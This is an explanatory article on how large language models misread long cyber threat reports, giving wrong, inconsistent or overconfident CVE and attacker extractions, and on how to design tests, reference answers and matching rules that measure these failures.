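# How large language models become inconsistent and overconfident on long technical documents, and how to measure it

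## What goes wrong when a model reads a long technical report

People use large language models to pull facts out of documents they have no time to read. In computer security, these are often threat reports, in which security companies and independent bloggers describe how a group broke into its victims' systems. An analyst gives the model a whole report and has it fill in a form with fields for which group carried out the attack, when the attack began, which software flaws the group used and how the group got in. Researchers call this task extraction. The fields leave little room for a nearly right answer. For example, a flaw has a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, such as CVE-2014-6321, and a number with one wrong digit belongs to a different flaw or to none.

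Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models on this task using 350 real reports and described three failures. A model can give a worse answer for a full report than for a single paragraph, name a different flaw when run again on the same report, and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

These errors matter because somebody may install fixes, or patches, based on the model's answer, and nobody can patch everything at once. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counts 57,883 new CVE records in the first eight months of 2026, and 674 new entries in the catalogues of flaws that attackers have exploited. (The site warns against dividing one figure by the other, because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which would raise only the larger count.) When attackers exploited a high-severity flaw in the third quarter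 of 2026, they first did so an average of three days after its disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Companies, however, take a median of 87 days to patch a flaw with known exploitation, according to a study by the credit-rating firm Moody's described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Patching teams therefore work through a queue, and a report that ties a flaw to an active group of attackers is a good reason to move that flaw to the front. If the model extracts the wrong CVE number from the report, the team will move the wrong flaw forward.

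### How the model arrives at an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. A long word splits into several tokens, and a CVE number generally does too.

The model takes in all the tokens so far (the instructions, the report and any part of the answer already written) and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This loop does not itself look up the finished CVE number or check it against the report. If the report mentions two flaws, a single token early in the number may determine which flaw the model identifies, and the tokens after it depend on that choice.

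How the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. The model's raw output is a score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and, as Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before it converts them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.2. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the software always picks the most likely token.

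At temperature zero, a model mostly gives the same answer every time, but Google Cloud warns that a small amount of variation is still possible, and Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the same warning for the company's model, Claude. Many current models do not let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and they cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. According to Real Python, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst using one of these models has to accept the level of randomness the supplier has chosen.

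The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including its own answer. The window's size is now rarely the problem when a model reads a long report badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and the longest report that Mezzi and colleagues used has about 28,000, less than 3% of that. But a model can still misread a report that fits in its window. Anthropic states in *Context windows*, a guide for developers, that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, and calls this effect "context rot".

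### A worse answer than on one paragraph

Mezzi and colleagues give one example of the drop. A model extracted everything correctly from one paragraph of a threat report. When given the complete report, it returned multiple groups and start dates for an attack that had one of each. A single example doesn't measure the drop, and this one doesn't show whether length caused the errors, because a full report differs from a paragraph in other ways.

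To measure the drop, a tester needs reference answers, usually made by people, and a way to score the model's list against them. Suppose the attackers used five flaws and the model lists six, of which four are right.

- Precision is the share of listed items that are right: 4 of 6, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of true items that the model found: 4 of 5, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

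F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that listed a hundred flaws, including all five real ones, would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.05. Its F1 would be 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.53.

The two kinds of error have different consequences for the patching team. In the example, the team moves two flaws that had nothing to do with the attack up its queue and spends time on them, but doesn't move up one flaw that the attackers did use. F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A team that worries more about a break-in than about wasted time should ask for precision and recall separately.

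More text makes the list worse, Mezzi and colleagues suggest, because a real report discusses more than the attack it is about. It also mentions other groups that have used the same method and other methods the same group has used elsewhere, and the model mistakes these for part of the answer.

Later work bears this out. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, ran two low-cost models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the same collection of reports. GPT-6.1 Sol found about 90% of the reference flaws, but only about 6% of the flaws it listed counted as right. That second figure looks worse than it is, because Qian counted every flaw a model listed, while the reference answers hold only the main ones for each attack. Still, one of the cheaper models listed 15 CVE numbers per report on average where the reference answers had at most two. In a weighted tally of sampled extractions from the two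 cheaper models, 65.6% were background mentions, real names and numbers that belonged to some other event. Only 1.2% had no support in the report at all. (Two other language models did the labelling, so these shares are less secure than they would be with expert readers.)

Fabrication, where the model gives a specific answer about something the document does not contain, seems to be the lesser problem on this task, though it is the usual worry about language models. For all three models, at least 99.7% of the wrongly listed CVE numbers did appear in the text. An analyst who checks a wrong answer by searching the report for the CVE number will therefore nearly always find it. To catch the error, the analyst has to read the passage around the number and work out which attack it describes.

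### A different flaw on the second run

The analyst runs the identical request again, and the model fills in the form with a different CVE number. Mezzi and colleagues describe the result as patching two different flaws. Someone must then go back to the report to settle which number is right, which takes time when there are only three days. A team that runs the model only once never learns that its answers disagree.

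Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer when someone runs the identical input again. Published results mostly give averages, so inconsistency is easy to miss. Suppose a model names the right flaw for 80 out of 100 reports on Monday, and for 80 of the same 100 on Tuesday. The score is the same on both days, but if Tuesday's 20 failures are all on reports the model got right on Monday, 40 of the 100 answers have changed between right and wrong.

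*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several rewordings of each question and found that individual answers flipped between right and wrong while average accuracy stayed stable. Rewording a question is a harsher test than repeating it, so these results can't be used to estimate how often answers flip on identical input. In both cases, though, a stable average can hide the flips.

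For the same reason, one should read the extraction results of Mezzi and colleagues with some care. They ran each model ten times on the same input, and the intervals they computed for precision, recall and F1 were never wider than 0.02. Those intervals are narrow, but they describe scores over the whole set of reports. A larger number of individual answers could have changed between runs, with newly correct answers offsetting newly wrong ones.

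### A wrong answer with high confidence

A new report has no reference answers, so an analyst or automated pipeline needs another way to decide which of the model's answers to accept. The natural choice is confidence, a number from 0 to 1 taken as the model's probability that its answer is right. A tester can compute it from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, if the supplier reveals them, or ask the model for a figure.

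In an example from Mezzi and colleagues, a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to the name of an attack group and 0.20 to a vulnerability, CVE-2014-6321. A pipeline that accepts anything above 0.5 would record the group and discard the vulnerability. That is sensible only if the scores reflect how likely each answer is to be correct. If 0.90 is too high, the organisation may blame the wrong attackers and prepare for the wrong kind of opponent, and if 0.20 is too low, a real vulnerability goes unpatched.

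A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. It is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when the reverse is true.

Two scores are in common use, and zero is best for both. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.25 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 25 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers given with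 high confidence raise the score most.

Models can be far more confident than accurate on threat reports. In Qian's tests, the two cheaper models reported average confidence of 80 to over 90 out of 100, but only 5% to 32% of their answers were right. GPT-6.1 Sol did no better, with an ECE between 0.63 and 0.94 depending on the kind of fact. Strict scoring explains some of the low accuracy, but Qian found that the models were still overconfident after relabelling gave them credit for relevant items missing from the reference answers. At these confidence levels, a rule that accepts answers with confidence above 0.8 would accept nearly all of them.

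### Why each failure needs its own test

A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another, though people tend to assume it does. For example, a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out the genes that passed a statistical threshold. Repeated requests typically returned identical lists, but some of those lists had no gene in common with the reference calculation. A tester who only reran the request would have missed these errors.

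One measure of consistency shows how it is independent of accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and scored its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 whether all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

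Calibration is separate from accuracy and consistency. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but most of its answers are wrong and its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which ones to check. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how models put the likelihood of an event into words, and found that they were consistent from run to run but poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature improved calibration slightly but reduced consistency considerably.

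The three properties have also changed at different rates as models improved. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose and calibration improved noticeably, but the models still often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tests were of agents, which are models that browse the web or handle customer requests with software tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle threat reports. The results are still a reason for a patching team to rerun its own tests when it moves to a newer model, even if the supplier can show that the new one is more accurate.

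## A worked case: three models on 350 cyber threat reports

Mezzi and colleagues tested for all three failures on the same reports, so their study shows how such tests work and how they can mislead. They doubted earlier claims that language models extract threat information accurately, because those tests used such short texts. They list four earlier papers with inputs of 18 to 106 words. Three of these gave precision figures, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. The reports in their own study average 3,009 words, and the longest has 21,569.

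### The reports and the reference answers

The reports come from a collection that Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) built for *Software Updates Strategies*, a study of how quickly companies should install patches. The collection covers about 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are groups of professional attackers who tailor their methods to a target and try to stay hidden. A campaign here means one operation by one group, starting on a particular date.

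Two researchers independently read the reports and noted the date of each campaign, the flaws the group exploited and how it got in. A third researcher settled their differences. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two readers scored 1 for flaws, 0.976 for dates and 0.863 for how the group got in. The score for flaws suggests that careful readers agree on which CVE numbers belong to the attack.

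Some features of the collection still affect the models' scores. In 190 of the campaigns, the group exploited no known software flaw, so the right answer is an empty field and any CVE number a model lists is an error. Di Tizio and colleagues also pooled their sources, so if one report named one flaw and a second report named another, they recorded both. Mezzi and colleagues count 350 reports for 350 campaigns, which suggests that a model saw one report per campaign and could lose marks for missing a flaw that only another report mentions. Qian later counted only 315 distinct reports in the same collection. Seven of them use a codename such as "Operation Troy" and never name the group, so a model can only get the group from memory.

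### The five steps

Mezzi and colleagues gave the reports to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model's context window held at least 128,000 tokens, so even the longest report fitted easily.

The prompt gave the model the role of a threat analyst, set out the task in steps and required the answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. The model had to supply the group, the campaign (the group plus the start date), the flaws and the attack methods. It had to choose the attack methods from a fixed list that included "spear-phishing attachment" (a harmful file in an email written for the victim) and "drive-by compromise" (a website that infects its visitors).

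1. In the first step, the model got the instructions and the report but no examples. Researchers call this zero-shot.
2. In the second, the prompt also contained a few solved examples (few-shot). The ones that Mezzi and colleagues print are phrases, not whole reports. For instance, they pair "has been linked to a watering hole attack" with "drive-by compromise".
3. In the third, they fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on reports with their reference answers. They set aside a random 70% of the collection for examples and training and kept 30%, about 105 reports, for testing.
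4. In the fourth, they ran each model ten times on identical input, at temperature zero and with the same seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. They turned the ten scores into an interval by bootstrapping: software draws scores from the ten at random, allowing repeats, takes their average, and does this many times over. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those averages.
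5. In the fifth, they computed a confidence for each field by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 would give 0.89. They then calculated the ECE and the Brier score. They could do this only for GPT-4o, because the other two models did not reveal token probabilities.

The models also did a second task, with no report to read. Given a group's name and a short description, each model had to state from memory the group's goals, type, country and attack methods, and the security flaws the group exploits. This task tests recall, so a poor score on it is not evidence that a model reads badly.

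### What the models extracted

These are the F1 scores for extraction from the full reports:

| Field | Model | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| | Gemini | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Campaign | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| | Gemini | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| | Mistral | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Flaw | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
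| | Gemini | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Attack method | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| | Gemini | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| | Mistral | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Without examples, the models were best at naming the group. They did worse on the campaign, which counts as correct only if both the group and the start date are correct. Campaign scores were 12 to 15 points lower than group scores, so in roughly one report in seven the model named the right group but gave the wrong date.

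About three in ten of the flaws a model listed were wrong (precision 0.67 to 0.72), but it missed only about one in ten of the true ones (recall 0.87 to 0.90). This fits the explanation by Mezzi and colleagues that models confuse the attack with other groups and attacks mentioned in a report. Di Tizio and colleagues had already seen the same error in a dataset built by simpler software, where one group was credited with flaws from a report on the Poison Ivy malware that describes campaigns by several groups. They predicted that any automatic procedure would collect CVE numbers that a human reader can see are irrelevant, such as those from past campaigns.

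The models had the most trouble with attack methods. A report usually describes the method without using the listed term, so the reader has to match the description to a term on the list. The human readers found this hard too. Of their 42 disagreements, 27 were about attack methods.

Mezzi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an excerpt from a report on a campaign by the group APT37. The excerpt can support two answers, that the attackers sent spear-phishing links or that nobody knows how they got in. The reference answer is spear-phishing links, which a person would reach by considering the context. "Unknown" is still a plausible answer, because Di Tizio and colleagues could not determine the attack method for 47 of the campaigns. The excerpt does not illustrate the effect of length well, because Mezzi and colleagues say the text becomes contradictory when taken out of context.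 A model that saw only part of this report might do worse than one that saw it all.

### What examples and fine-tuning changed

Giving the models a few examples had mixed effects in Mezzi and colleagues' table, though they conclude that it does not improve performance. For all three models, F1 rose by 3 to 6 points for flaws and fell by 3 to 7 points for groups. Across the twelve combinations of model and field, five scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same.

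Some of these changes may be chance. A score of 0.87 on 105 reports has a standard error of about 0.03, since

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{105}} \approx 0.033$$

A drop of three points could therefore come from which reports happened to be in the test set. Still, *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven open models on labeling attack techniques in single sentences. It also found no statistically significant gain from including three solved examples in the prompt.

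Fine-tuning did more damage, lowering ten of the twelve F1 scores and cutting Mistral's score for groups from 0.89 to 0.68. The big exception was Gemini on attack methods, where F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.87, with gains in both precision and recall. A plausible reason is that attack methods come from a short list, and a few of them are much more common than the rest. Some form of spear phishing appears in 252 of the campaigns. Training on a couple of hundred reports can teach a model the usual answers and how the human readers applied the terms, but not which CVE number belongs to a report it has never seen.

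Gemini's handling of flaws also changed in a way that F1 doesn't show. After fine-tuning, its precision rose from 0.69 to 0.81 and its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.63. A patching team using its list would see fewer irrelevant flaws but miss more than a third of the real ones. Some teams might accept that for a first pass, but few would if they relied on the model alone to read the report.

The fine-tuned results for GPT-4o and Mistral need more caution, because they are identical. Precision, recall and F1 match to two decimals in all four extraction fields and all five fields of the memory task, a total of 27 matching numbers for models from two different companies. Without fine-tuning, the two models scored differently on almost everything. The most likely explanation is a copying error, but the tables don't show which model the numbers belong to. Mezzi and colleagues discuss the two models'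 results together without mentioning the match. The match is still in their latest preprint, and the abstract of the version published in the proceedings of the ARES 2025 security conference mentions no correction.

Setting both rows aside would be safest, and would leave only Gemini's results as evidence on fine-tuning. Gemini got worse on three fields and much better on the fourth. One model's mixed results are too little to conclude that fine-tuning fails on this task.

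### What the models knew without a report

From memory, the models could name few of the flaws a group had exploited. F1 without examples was 0.08 for GPT-4o, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.19 for Mistral, against 0.76 to 0.80 when they had a report to read. The questions differ, since the memory task covers all of a group's campaigns and a report covers mainly one, but the gap is wide enough to show that the extraction scores did not come mostly from memory. All the reports predate the models' training, and Mezzi and colleagues expected the models to know them, so models that were mostly remembering the flaws should have done far better without the text.

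The models did better on a group's country (0.70 to 0.78) and goals (0.72 to 0.85). On the group's type (criminal group, state actor or spy), GPT-4o scored 0.50, while Gemini and Mistral scored 0.02. A model guessing at random among three types would be right about a third of the time, so 0.02 suggests that these two models gave their answers in a form the scoring did not accept, rather than the almost complete lack of knowledge that Mezzi and colleagues infer. Gemini's score rose to 0.54 once the prompt contained a few examples, which fits this explanation. When a score is worse than guessing, a tester should read the raw answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

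Fine-tuning produced the most extreme result in the study. GPT-4o's precision and recall for flaws fell to 0.00, and its ECE on that field rose from 0.15 to 0.91 because it was almost certain of its wrong answers.

### Repeated runs and confidence

The ten repeats gave narrow intervals. Mezzi and colleagues report that the widest was 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for the memory task, but their table includes an extraction interval, for fine-tuned GPT-4o's recall on flaws, that runs from 0.71 to 0.74. They computed no intervals for the models without examples, so the study doesn't measure consistency for the simplest set-up, which is also the one an analyst is most likely to use.

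Several scores in the main table fall outside the intervals for the same model and field. When prompted with a few examples, GPT-4o has an F1 of 0.72 for campaigns in the main table, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 0.70. The main scores apparently come from a separate run, which differed from the ten repeats by more than the repeats differed from one another. The intervals therefore understate how much even the average scores can vary.

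Calibration varied a good deal from field to field. Each cell gives GPT-4o's ECE for extraction, followed by its Brier score:

| Field | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Flaw | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack method | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |

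Adding examples made ECE worse on every field, though by only 0.01 for groups and campaigns. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the ECE for campaigns, from 0.25 to 0.48, but improved it for flaws, from 0.28 to 0.18. Attack methods have the lowest ECE without examples (0.13) but by far the highest Brier score, so their low ECE is misleading.

The abstract describes the models as overconfident, but ECE cannot show this because it ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. If the calibration run was as accurate as the main one, the ECE for campaigns after fine-tuning is too high to come from overconfidence alone. With 58% of the answers right, a model that was fully confident in every answer would have an ECE of only 0.42.

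### Whether length explains the errors

Mezzi and colleagues say that performance degrades because of the greater length and complexity of real reports. Their main evidence is the list of earlier papers, where precision was 0.83 to 0.89 on short texts. Beside these they put a precision of 0.76 for their own reports, which is about what Gemini and Mistral averaged over the four fields without examples. (GPT-4o averaged 0.70.)

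The papers being compared differ in much more than text length. Two of the short-text papers date from 2020 and 2022, before any of the three models existed. Both present datasets for named-entity recognition, the task of marking every name of a given kind in a sentence. Marking a group that had nothing to do with the attack is correct in that task but an error in the one Mezzi and colleagues set. Precision could therefore be lower in their task even if the texts were equally long.

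The study's own results also fit poorly with length as the main cause. The models' precision for groups in full reports was 0.87 to 0.89, as good as any result in the short-text papers. For attack methods in the same reports, GPT-4o's precision was 0.53. Length can't account for that difference, because both results come from the same reports.

Ryan and colleagues' result points the other way. Their sentences averaged 17.8 words, as short as any in the list, yet the best of their seven models reached an F1 of only 0.22. It had to choose from 211 attack techniques, and several could apply to one sentence. Comparing this result with the 0.62 to 0.74 for attack methods on full reports would imply that longer texts make models about three times as accurate. That comparison would be absurd, but it is the same kind as those made with the rest of the list.

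The other evidence is the single example in which a model listed extra groups and start dates when given the full report. The scores show that this error was not typical. Each campaign has one group and one start date, so a model that often listed extra ones would have lower precision than recall. But precision equals recall to two decimals for groups and campaigns, for every model, with and without examples and after fine-tuning. The models therefore gave one answer per report on average, and could have listed two groups for some reports only if they left the field blank for about as many others.

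Mezzi and colleagues used reports of widely varying length, so they could have compared scores for the shorter and longer ones, with the same models, questions and scoring. They report no such comparison. It would have been a better test of the effect of length, because it would have shown whether scores fell as the reports got longer. It still would not have isolated length, since long reports may also describe more complicated attacks. The study is good evidence that these models made many mistakes on full reports, but weak evidence that length was the reason.

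### The same reports with newer models

Qian's test, which used the same collection and the same split into training and test reports, is the closest thing to a replication. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall for flaws was 90%, the same as that of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 without examples. Newer models may be no better at this. The pooled reference answers may also set a ceiling, since no model can extract a flaw that its report does not mention.

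Precision for flaws was 0.67 to 0.72 in the older study, but about 0.06 for GPT-6.1 Sol in the newer one. Qian attributes the difference to the stricter counting rule, since Mezzi and colleagues scored only the main flaws of an attack. On the same reports, that choice apparently changed precision by a factor of more than ten, whereas Mezzi and colleagues attribute a drop of 7 to 13 points to length.

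## Choosing the documents and deciding what counts as a correct answer

If the choice of which flaws to count can change precision tenfold on the same reports, a tester has to decide how to score answers before running any model. The scoring depends on which documents the test uses and who wrote the reference answers, so the tester has to make those choices first.

### Real or generated documents

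Real reports are the natural choice because analysts read them. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from articles that Microsoft's threat analysts handle daily, with reference answers from security experts. They object to multiple-choice tests because analysts almost never identify an attacker by picking from four options. Multiple choice can also remove the hardest part of extraction, which is deciding which of the many names in a report belong to the attack.

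Nobody has a complete list of the facts in a real report, and people who try to compile one miss things. A tester can instead start from a list of facts and generate documents around it, as the RIKER study did, which makes the reference answers complete and lets the tester control the documents' length. But a generated report contains misleading background only if the tester adds it, and background mentions caused most of the errors in Qian's sample.

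Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRID*, tried something in between. They had a model extract the facts from real articles and then rewrite each article, deleting any security details it had not extracted. The edited text matches its answers closely, but the deletions can remove the background that misleads models. They used the edited articles only for training and tested on complete ones. Tests of whether a model can ignore background should also use unedited reports.

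### Who writes the reference answers

Software can produce reference answers with little effort, but it makes many mistakes. In *Uncovering Reliable Indicators*, Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025) counted these mistakes for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as web addresses and file fingerprints. Two analysts read ten reports and confirmed 517 indicators. A pattern-matching program, IoC Searcher, missed 9 of them and added 126 false ones, including harmless sites such as github.com. The lists on AlienVault, a platform for sharing threat data, missed 67 and included 64 false ones, most of which did not appear in the reports. If a tester used IoC Searcher's output as the reference, a model would lose marks for correctly leaving out github.com.

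People do better but take longer, and papers often say little about how those people worked. Froudakis and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on extracting indicators, and only one had published both its code and data. In their own method, a model suggests a label for each indicator and explains it, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. This cut the analysts' time by 43%, and junior analysts made fewer errors than they did without help. Froudakis and colleagues used the method to produce a public set of 1,791 indicators from 50 reports.

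A busy analyst may accept a suggestion that is plausible but wrong. If the suggestions come from the model under test, any mistakes the analyst accepts will count as correct answers. It is safer to use a different model for the suggestions, and to have people label a few reports without suggestions for comparison.

The people writing the correct answers should work from the same text the model will get. Those who wrote the answers for the 350-report collection may not have, because its sources were pooled. They also need to know whether to list every flaw a report mentions or only those used in the attack, and the model's prompt must contain the same instruction.

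### How many documents in each length band

A test of length sorts the reports into bands, from short to long, and needs enough reports in each band to tell a real drop from chance. If accuracy is $p_1$ in one band and $p_2$ in another, the number of reports needed per band is roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 reports per band, and detecting a drop from 80% to 60% takes about 80. If Mezzi and colleagues had split their 105 test reports into three equal bands, the smallest drop they could reliably have detected would have been about 30 points. The formula assumes one answer per report. A tester learns less from ten facts in one report than from one fact in each of ten reports, because a model that misreads a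 report will often get several of its facts wrong.

The tester also needs separate documents for adjusting the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, describes tuning and reporting results on the same items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the share. With a few hundred reports, tuning on a few dozen would leave far more for comparing the bands.

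### Keeping out documents the model saw in training

A model's training data may include a public report and news coverage of the attack it describes. The model can then answer from memory, so the test no longer measures reading.

To check whether a model is answering from memory, a tester can ask for the same facts without supplying the report. Mezzi and colleagues' memory task was a rough version of this. If the model does well without a document, the tester should drop that document. The tester can also change a CVE number in a copy of the report and ask the model for it. If the model returns the original number, it did not take it from the copy.

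Reports published after the model's training data ends are safer, though a new report may describe an old attack, and the tester will need newer reports for the next model. The tester should also switch off web search so that the model can't look up published answers.

The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. But outsiders can't check private answers for mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the documents with their answers and keep the rest private.

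### Why a test needs a matching rule

Suppose a model answers that the group APT29 used Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that real attackers also use. The reference answer is "Cobalt Strike Beacon", the part of the tool that runs on the victim's computer. *Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) uses this example to show that someone has to decide whether the model's answer is correct. An analyst who wants to know which tool the group used would probably accept it. A program that compares the two names letter by letter would reject it and count the error twice, because the model's answer lowers precision and the unmatched reference answer lowers recall.

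Hakim and Song's own rule ignores capital letters and a leading "the" or "a". Two names match if they are identical, if one contains the other, or if they share at least half the words of the shorter name, after trimming word endings. "Cobalt Strike" therefore matches "Cobalt Strike Beacon", but taken literally, the rule also matches "APT3" with "APT37", which are different groups.

A matching rule that suits tool names can therefore be wrong for other fields. CVE numbers need an exact match, group names need a list of aliases, and dates need a rule for whether "March 2017" matches "14 March 2017". Mezzi and colleagues give formulas for precision and recall but no rule for matching names or dates.

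Free-text answers are even harder to score. In a pilot test by Chen and colleagues, a common score based on shared words was higher for a sparse summary than for a detailed one that analysts preferred.

### How much the rule changes the result

Hakim and Song examined twelve systems and benchmarks for turning threat reports into knowledge graphs, collections of statements such as "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". Only five of the publications stated a matching rule precisely enough for someone else to program it. Three named a type of similarity but left out the software that measures it or the threshold for a match, and four gave no rule. These counts are approximate because one person classified the publications in a single pass and may have missed rules that appear only in code.

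Hakim and Song tested how much the scoring rule affects the result by scoring one set of predictions under seven rules. Their own system had made the predictions with GPT-4o on 149 reports. F1 was 0.16 when statements had to match exactly and 0.70 under a loose rule that compares meanings numerically. Published scores can also be sensitive to the rule. A system called CTIKG had a precision of 0.92 in its own paper and 0.51 under Hakim and Song's rule.

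The scoring rule can also change which system looks better. Hakim and Song scored ten systems on 50 shared documents under eight rules, and 11 of the 45 pairwise rankings reversed under at least one rule, counting reversals of any size. GraphRAG scored 0.000 under exact matching and 0.414 under a rule that ignored the relation between subject and object. The predictions came from Huang and colleagues, who had run all the language-model systems on the same small model. That isolates the effect of the rule but doesn't show which system is best in normal use. The documents averaged only 191 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about full reports.

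Some testers pool all their reports before matching, so a prediction from one report can match a reference answer from another. Pooling raised the number of matches counted as correct by 6.4% for Hakim and Song's system. They found the fault in their own software and in other public tools. Pooling is especially risky for threat reports, because a model may wrongly list a flaw that a report mentions only as background. If that flaw is a reference answer for another report, pooling counts the error as correct.

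Hakim and Song then compared ten mechanical rules with human judgment on 378 items that three reviewers had checked for Huang and colleagues. No rule agreed with the reviewers on more than 71% of items, and exact matching missed 40% of the matches the reviewers accepted. A language model acting as judge agreed with them on 86%.

The reviewers could accept a statement that the article supported even if the reference answers lacked it, whereas a mechanical rule compares statements only with the reference answers. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from incomplete references. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdict and marked whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to side with it. The judge's real advantage could be smaller than 15 points.

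### Rules that discard answers before scoring

Software can also remove answers that look impossible. Hakim and Song wrote rules for doing this. For example, the rules discard any statement that a place exploited a software flaw, because a place can't do that. Hakim and Song scored the same saved output from seven models with and without the rules, so that nothing else differed between the two sets of scores.

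The rules raised precision by 0.0002 to 0.0125 for the four hosted models, which run on a supplier's servers, though the two smallest gains were within the variation between runs. The rules lowered precision by 0.010 to 0.030 for the three models that ran offline on the researchers' own computer. F1 fell for all seven because the rules also removed correct statements, which made up 31–47% of the removals for hosted models and 55–69% for offline ones.

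Hakim and Song had developed the rules on the output of strong models, which mostly use the labels the rules require. If a weaker model labels APT29 an "organisation" instead of a "threat actor", the software can discard a true statement about a flaw the group exploited. Such label mismatches accounted for about a third of the rules' actions on offline output and 9–18% on hosted output.

The validation rules raised Qwen2.5-7B's precision when the model was hosted and lowered it when the model ran offline. The effect of the rules can therefore depend on how a model is run as well as on the model itself, though this result comes from one model with one run per setting. A team that adds validation rules should test them on the exact set-up it will use.

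### When a model may act as judge

A program can compare CVE numbers exactly, so checking them doesn't require a judge. A judge is useful where correct answers can take many forms, such as a description of how the attackers got in, but it must be given explicit instructions. RAND, a research organisation, found that giving automatic graders a single scoring guide cut their error by 9 to 25 percentage points on open-ended tasks.

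The tester then has to compare the judge's decisions with people's on a representative sample. Overall agreement is not enough, because a judge can be good at accepting right answers and bad at rejecting wrong ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about students' faulty programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 60 out of 100 answers were right, a judge with those rates would accept about 88.

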